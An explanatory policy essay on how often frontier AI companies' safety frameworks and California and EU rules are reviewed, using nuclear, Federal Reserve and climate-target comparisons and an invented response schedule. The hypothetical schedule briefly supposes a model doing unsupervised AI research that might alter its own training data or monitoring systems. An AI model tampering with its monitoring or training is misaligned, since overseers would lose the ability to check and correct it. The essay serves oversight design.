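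Neither state requires a company to give notice before changing its framework. In California, a company can weaken a safeguard and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. It can also meet the yearly review requirement by rereading its framework and deciding that nothing needs to change.

California applies a similar schedule to the law itself. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year whether definitions such as "frontier model" need updating. This is close to the planned adaptation that McCray and colleagues looked for, because one body assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule.

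The EU code is more demanding about individual models. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes the six-monthly duty as a decision on whether to update its reports. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. OpenAI released at least six models in about five months of 2026, so the exception for upcoming releases could apply often. That does little harm if the new model arrives on time with its own report, but if the release is delayed, the old report stays out of date for longer.

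### Duties under company policies

| Company | Regular duties | Duties set off by events |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP | Risk Report every three to six months; outside review of procedural compliance about once a year; quarterly updates to the board on reported violations | Analysis of a significantly more capable model on public release, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
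| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Assessment of the framework at least every 12 months; decision every six months on updating model reports | New model report if, for example, further training or a serious incident undermines the case for accepting a model's risks |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Review of the framework at least once a year | Earlier review if something materially undermines the framework or the company's adherence to it; response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold |

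Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to catch progress between scheduled assessments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards, and sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. The gap should be wide enough that a model will not cross it before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. It may also test more often if progress speeds up.

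The response plan may include moving the alert threshold, provided Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the threshold was too low, but it also lets Google clear an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it, and the framework's section on updates and disclosures contains nothing about publishing such a change.

The RSP has no review date. Anthropic promises only to update it continually as it learns, and California's yearly review requirement probably applies to the company's separate compliance document. Anthropic has still revised the RSP eight times, which suggests that a company does not need a deadline to keep revising its policy.

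Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Formal outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their reviews will rarely come in time to change a decision. The company says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, and may later require this.

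### How well companies have kept their schedules

In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, which it said had let its teams draw out the models' abilities better. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. Under the new rule, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would also trigger new tests.

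The company explained that its old three-month schedule had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is, so the complaint about rushed work is credible. Doubling the interval to six months solved the problem but made checks less frequent. The company could instead have kept quick tests every three months and added thorough ones every six.

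Anthropic appears to have kept its promise to publish a Risk Report at least every six months. Its policy links to the first report, from February 2026, and Amodei's September essay links to a redacted one from August. If the company published none in between, the gap was close to the six-month limit. The version of the policy that introduced the reports took effect on 24 February, and if the first report came out that day, the second was due by 24 August. In its review of the August report, METR judged Anthropic's models as of 15 July. If the report covered nothing later, the policy required publication by 14 August, 171 days after 24 February. The next report is due by February 2027.

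Since July, Anthropic has been allowed to leave developments from the 30 days before publication out of a report. Even if every report is on time, readers could be relying on seven-month-old information just before the next one appears. At the pace METR estimated in November, the length of tasks that models can complete grows almost fourfold in seven months. The 30-day analyses should cover part of the gap, but Anthropic decides whether a new model is risky enough to need one.

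There is less public evidence of the yearly compliance review. Anthropic first promised one in October 2024, but its log of policy updates lists no completed review as of 26 May 2026, 19 months later. The company may have commissioned one privately, since its policy does not commit it to publishing the findings. Even a one-page public summary would let outsiders confirm that the review took place.

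Google DeepMind has replaced each version of its framework within nine months, inside its yearly limit, and its next review is due by April 2027. OpenAI's first yearly assessment under California's law is due by 1 January 2027. Its deadline under the EU code may already have passed, because OpenAI counts 12 months from the date the code took effect, probably August 2025. However, it did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May 2026 and may treat writing it as the first assessment. OpenAI promises to publish material updates and the reasons for them, but not the assessments themselves.

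Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and he had apparently not announced a case by early December 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model. SB 53 requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves, so a vaguely worded framework is harder to enforce.

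### Evidence from other fields

Many countries require a full safety review of each nuclear power plant every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for these reviews covers 14 subjects, from the condition of equipment to emergency planning. Ten years would be far too long for AI models, but nuclear regulators also order reviews between the scheduled ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the EU had its nuclear plants undergo extra "stress tests".

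Central banks schedule strategy reviews separately from interest rate decisions. The US Federal Reserve reviews its strategy about every five years but normally meets eight times a year to set interest rates. In August 2020, after years of low inflation, it adopted a strategy of sometimes letting inflation run moderately above 2% to make up for earlier shortfalls. The Fed started raising rates in March 2022, and consumer price inflation passed 9% that June, but the Fed did not drop the make-up strategy until the scheduled review ended in August 2025. It kept its 2% goal in both reviews.

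The Fed's operational decisions thus dealt with the surprise, while its outdated strategy stayed in place for about three more years. A safety framework could fail in the same way. New filters and monitoring may handle a new danger for a while, but staff and outsiders who follow the framework would still be watching for the old one.

Corporate climate targets show what can happen when a promise has a date but nobody has to report the outcome. A 2025 study by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu found that, of 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020, 633 met their targets, 88 (about 9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them.

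Jiang and colleagues found that neither investors nor the media reacted significantly when companies missed their targets, although announcing the targets had earned the companies better press coverage and environmental ratings. Companies could therefore benefit from making a promise and later break it with almost no consequences. OpenAI's lapsed superalignment promise attracted more attention, mainly because one of the team's leaders complained publicly. If companies had to report every missed or abandoned target, disclosure would not depend on insiders speaking out.

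### Proposals for better schedules

The Fed's arrangement combines principles that change slowly with annexes that change quickly, and the EU's AI Act has a similar structure. A developer could set out its duties in a short main text and keep tests and technical safeguards in annexes that specialists can update. The main drawback is that important commitments may gradually move into the annexes, where fewer people have to approve a change. Even slow-changing principles can allow exceptions. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, and says it can imagine trading some of people's empowerment for more resilience.

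OpenAI has proposed reviews triggered by capability gains. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would pass the check.

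OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity keeps changing after models score 100% on a benchmark. But companies would have to agree on the same test text and scoring method, and two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do with tools.

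In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal to raise limits over time a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That goes too far, since a limit that will rise next year can still constrain a model today. His objection is stronger if the developer decides when to raise the limit, because the developer will be most tempted to raise it just as it reaches the limit. A schedule for raising limits would need a named outside judge and a minimum time between increases.

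A trigger can also be an activity or an incident. The safety documentation OpenAI proposed in September would tie reviews to training runs rather than dates. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Common reporting would let one company's accident prompt a review at the others. The main drawback of event triggers is that somebody has to keep watching and be ready to act, and frequent alarms would leave less time for careful work.

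Government reviewers face the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework that would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed. Making developers wait for late evaluations would fix this, but an understaffed agency could then hold up harmless models for months.

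Amodei proposes a wait before a new model helps to build the next one, which would create time for a review. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the take-off of self-improvement from far more advanced AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would total about 12 to 18 months.

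Anthropic's review times are another reason to think 14 days is too short. The company could start using a new model to develop its successor before the company's own analysis or the outside reviewers' comments were due. A 60-day wait would leave time for both, one after the other. It would also slow research, including at companies whose models turned out to be safe.

Amodei also wants evaluators with employee-like access to work inside AI companies. He writes in his November essay that Anthropic has started working with some. They could notice changes between formal reviews, without waiting for the company to declare that a threshold had been reached. But they might come to share the views of the people they work beside, and confidentiality rules could keep their concerns from the public.

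An expiry date would force a company's board to decide whether to keep its AI framework, because the framework would lapse unless the board renewed it. Canada's government and central bank similarly have to renew their agreement on inflation every five years. A company could remove an expiring safeguard by doing nothing, so it would be safer for permission to use a model to expire instead, perhaps six months after the last risk assessment. The likely drawback is that busy people would renew the text routinely and barely read it.

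Giving notice before weakening any rule would address the habit of changing a rule just before it applies. None of the three companies promises such notice for its safety framework. If Anthropic had been bound by a 60-day notice period, its narrower definition of insiders, dated 14 May 2025, could not have applied until 13 July. The company would have had to meet the wider standard for the first 52 days of ASL-3, or delay.

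That example also shows the drawback, because Anthropic's argument for the change may have been right. Companies would dispute what counts as weakening. A fairly simple rule would require notice whenever the new text would allow conduct that breached the old one. An emergency exception could allow immediate changes if an outside body approved them.

Change logs that give reasons take little more than staff time to write, and the EU code and California already require companies to explain material changes. The quality of the logs varies. Google lists six changes for version 3.1 of its framework, such as a higher level of security for several risks, with little explanation, and it lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0. Anthropic explains its changes at much greater length, though outsiders have found omissions. A log would be more reliable if the company attached a full comparison of the old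 and new texts, as Anthropic does for most of its recent versions.

When a company changes one document, it should check the documents that depend on it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it updated its policy on reporting violations to match version 3.0 of the RSP. OpenAI will soon need to do the same. The third tier for cyber offence in its Frontier Governance Framework closely follows the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which the company is rewriting. If it changes only one, its staff will have two different definitions of nearly the same danger. These checks take time and would lead to more revisions, some of them trivial.

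Some of these designs would work better as laws than as promises. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to an agency with the power to act on them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments make policy repeatedly and strengthen rules as capabilities evolve. But legislatures are slow, as the EU found when it had to amend its AI Act to change a few dates.

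*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei argues that a US federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, and that states should be free to go beyond them in most areas. A state could then respond to new capabilities even if Congress failed to update the law, but companies would have to keep up with several sets of rules that change at different times.

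### A capability jump two months after a yearly review

Suppose a company finishes its yearly framework review on 1 March 2027. On 1 May, tests show a sudden jump in ability: a model in internal use can now carry out weeks of AI research without supervision. If only the yearly review applied, the company would not have to reconsider its framework until 1 March 2028, 305 days after the jump. At METR's estimated pace, the length of task that models can complete would grow about sevenfold in that time.

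The three companies' current policies would all require action sooner. Anthropic's policy, the only one that sets a number of days, would give the company 30 days to publish an analysis after the company itself determined that the model posed significantly greater risks. Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan if the model had reached an alert threshold, and would review its framework early if the jump in capabilities had materially undermined the framework. For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI would update its report on the model if the jump undermined the case for accepting the model's risks.

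The schedule below combines several of the designs. All its deadlines are invented. Stricter rules can take effect at once, while weaker ones need 60 days' notice.

| Date | Document | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | Safety framework | Head of testing | Reports the jump to the officer responsible for the framework, who stops the use of the model in research on more capable models |
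| 8 May | Safety framework | Responsible officer | Decides in writing whether the model has reached a threshold, and assumes that it has if tests cannot rule this out |
| 15 May | Behaviour specification | Model behaviour team | Adds a rule that the model must ask before altering training data or monitoring systems |
| 15 May | Usage policy | Policy team | Records that customers need no new rule until the company plans a release |
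| 31 May | Risk analysis | Safety team | Publishes the analysis and sends outside reviewers the full version |
| 30 June | Safety framework | Board | Reads the reviewers' comments, then votes on new tests and safeguards; any stricter rules take effect that day, with reasons in the change log |
| 29 August | Safety framework | Board | Can bring weaker rules into effect from this date, if it gave notice on 30 June |
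| Day of release | System card | Release team | Publishes the test results and the safeguards now in place |
| 1 March 2028 | All of the above | Outside assessor | Carries out the yearly review and checks whether the tests caught the jump early enough |

The company could resume research with the model after the board's vote on 30 June, so the wait would last 60 days, the shortest period that Amodei proposes for law. The wait after a false alarm would be much shorter, because the responsible officer could clear the model on 8 May. That officer would be under pressure to clear it, which is why the schedule treats inconclusive test results as the worst case.

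If the tests missed the jump altogether, the company might not notice until the following March. A second assessment each September would roughly halve the longest possible delay. It would also add work, and Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that the extra assessment should be small enough not to crowd out better testing.

OpenAI's handling of Astra gives a rough idea of how demanding these deadlines are. The company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under the invented schedule, a decision would then have been due by 14 August and a revised framework by 6 October. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and had apparently still not published a revised framework two months after the October deadline.

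The October deadline would have fallen five days after OpenAI's second pause ended, so a new framework could have included the first lessons from both pauses. But OpenAI described further safeguards in November, so a framework adopted in October might have needed changes within weeks. If the company had put its monitoring rules in an annex, it could have updated them then without revising the rest of the framework.
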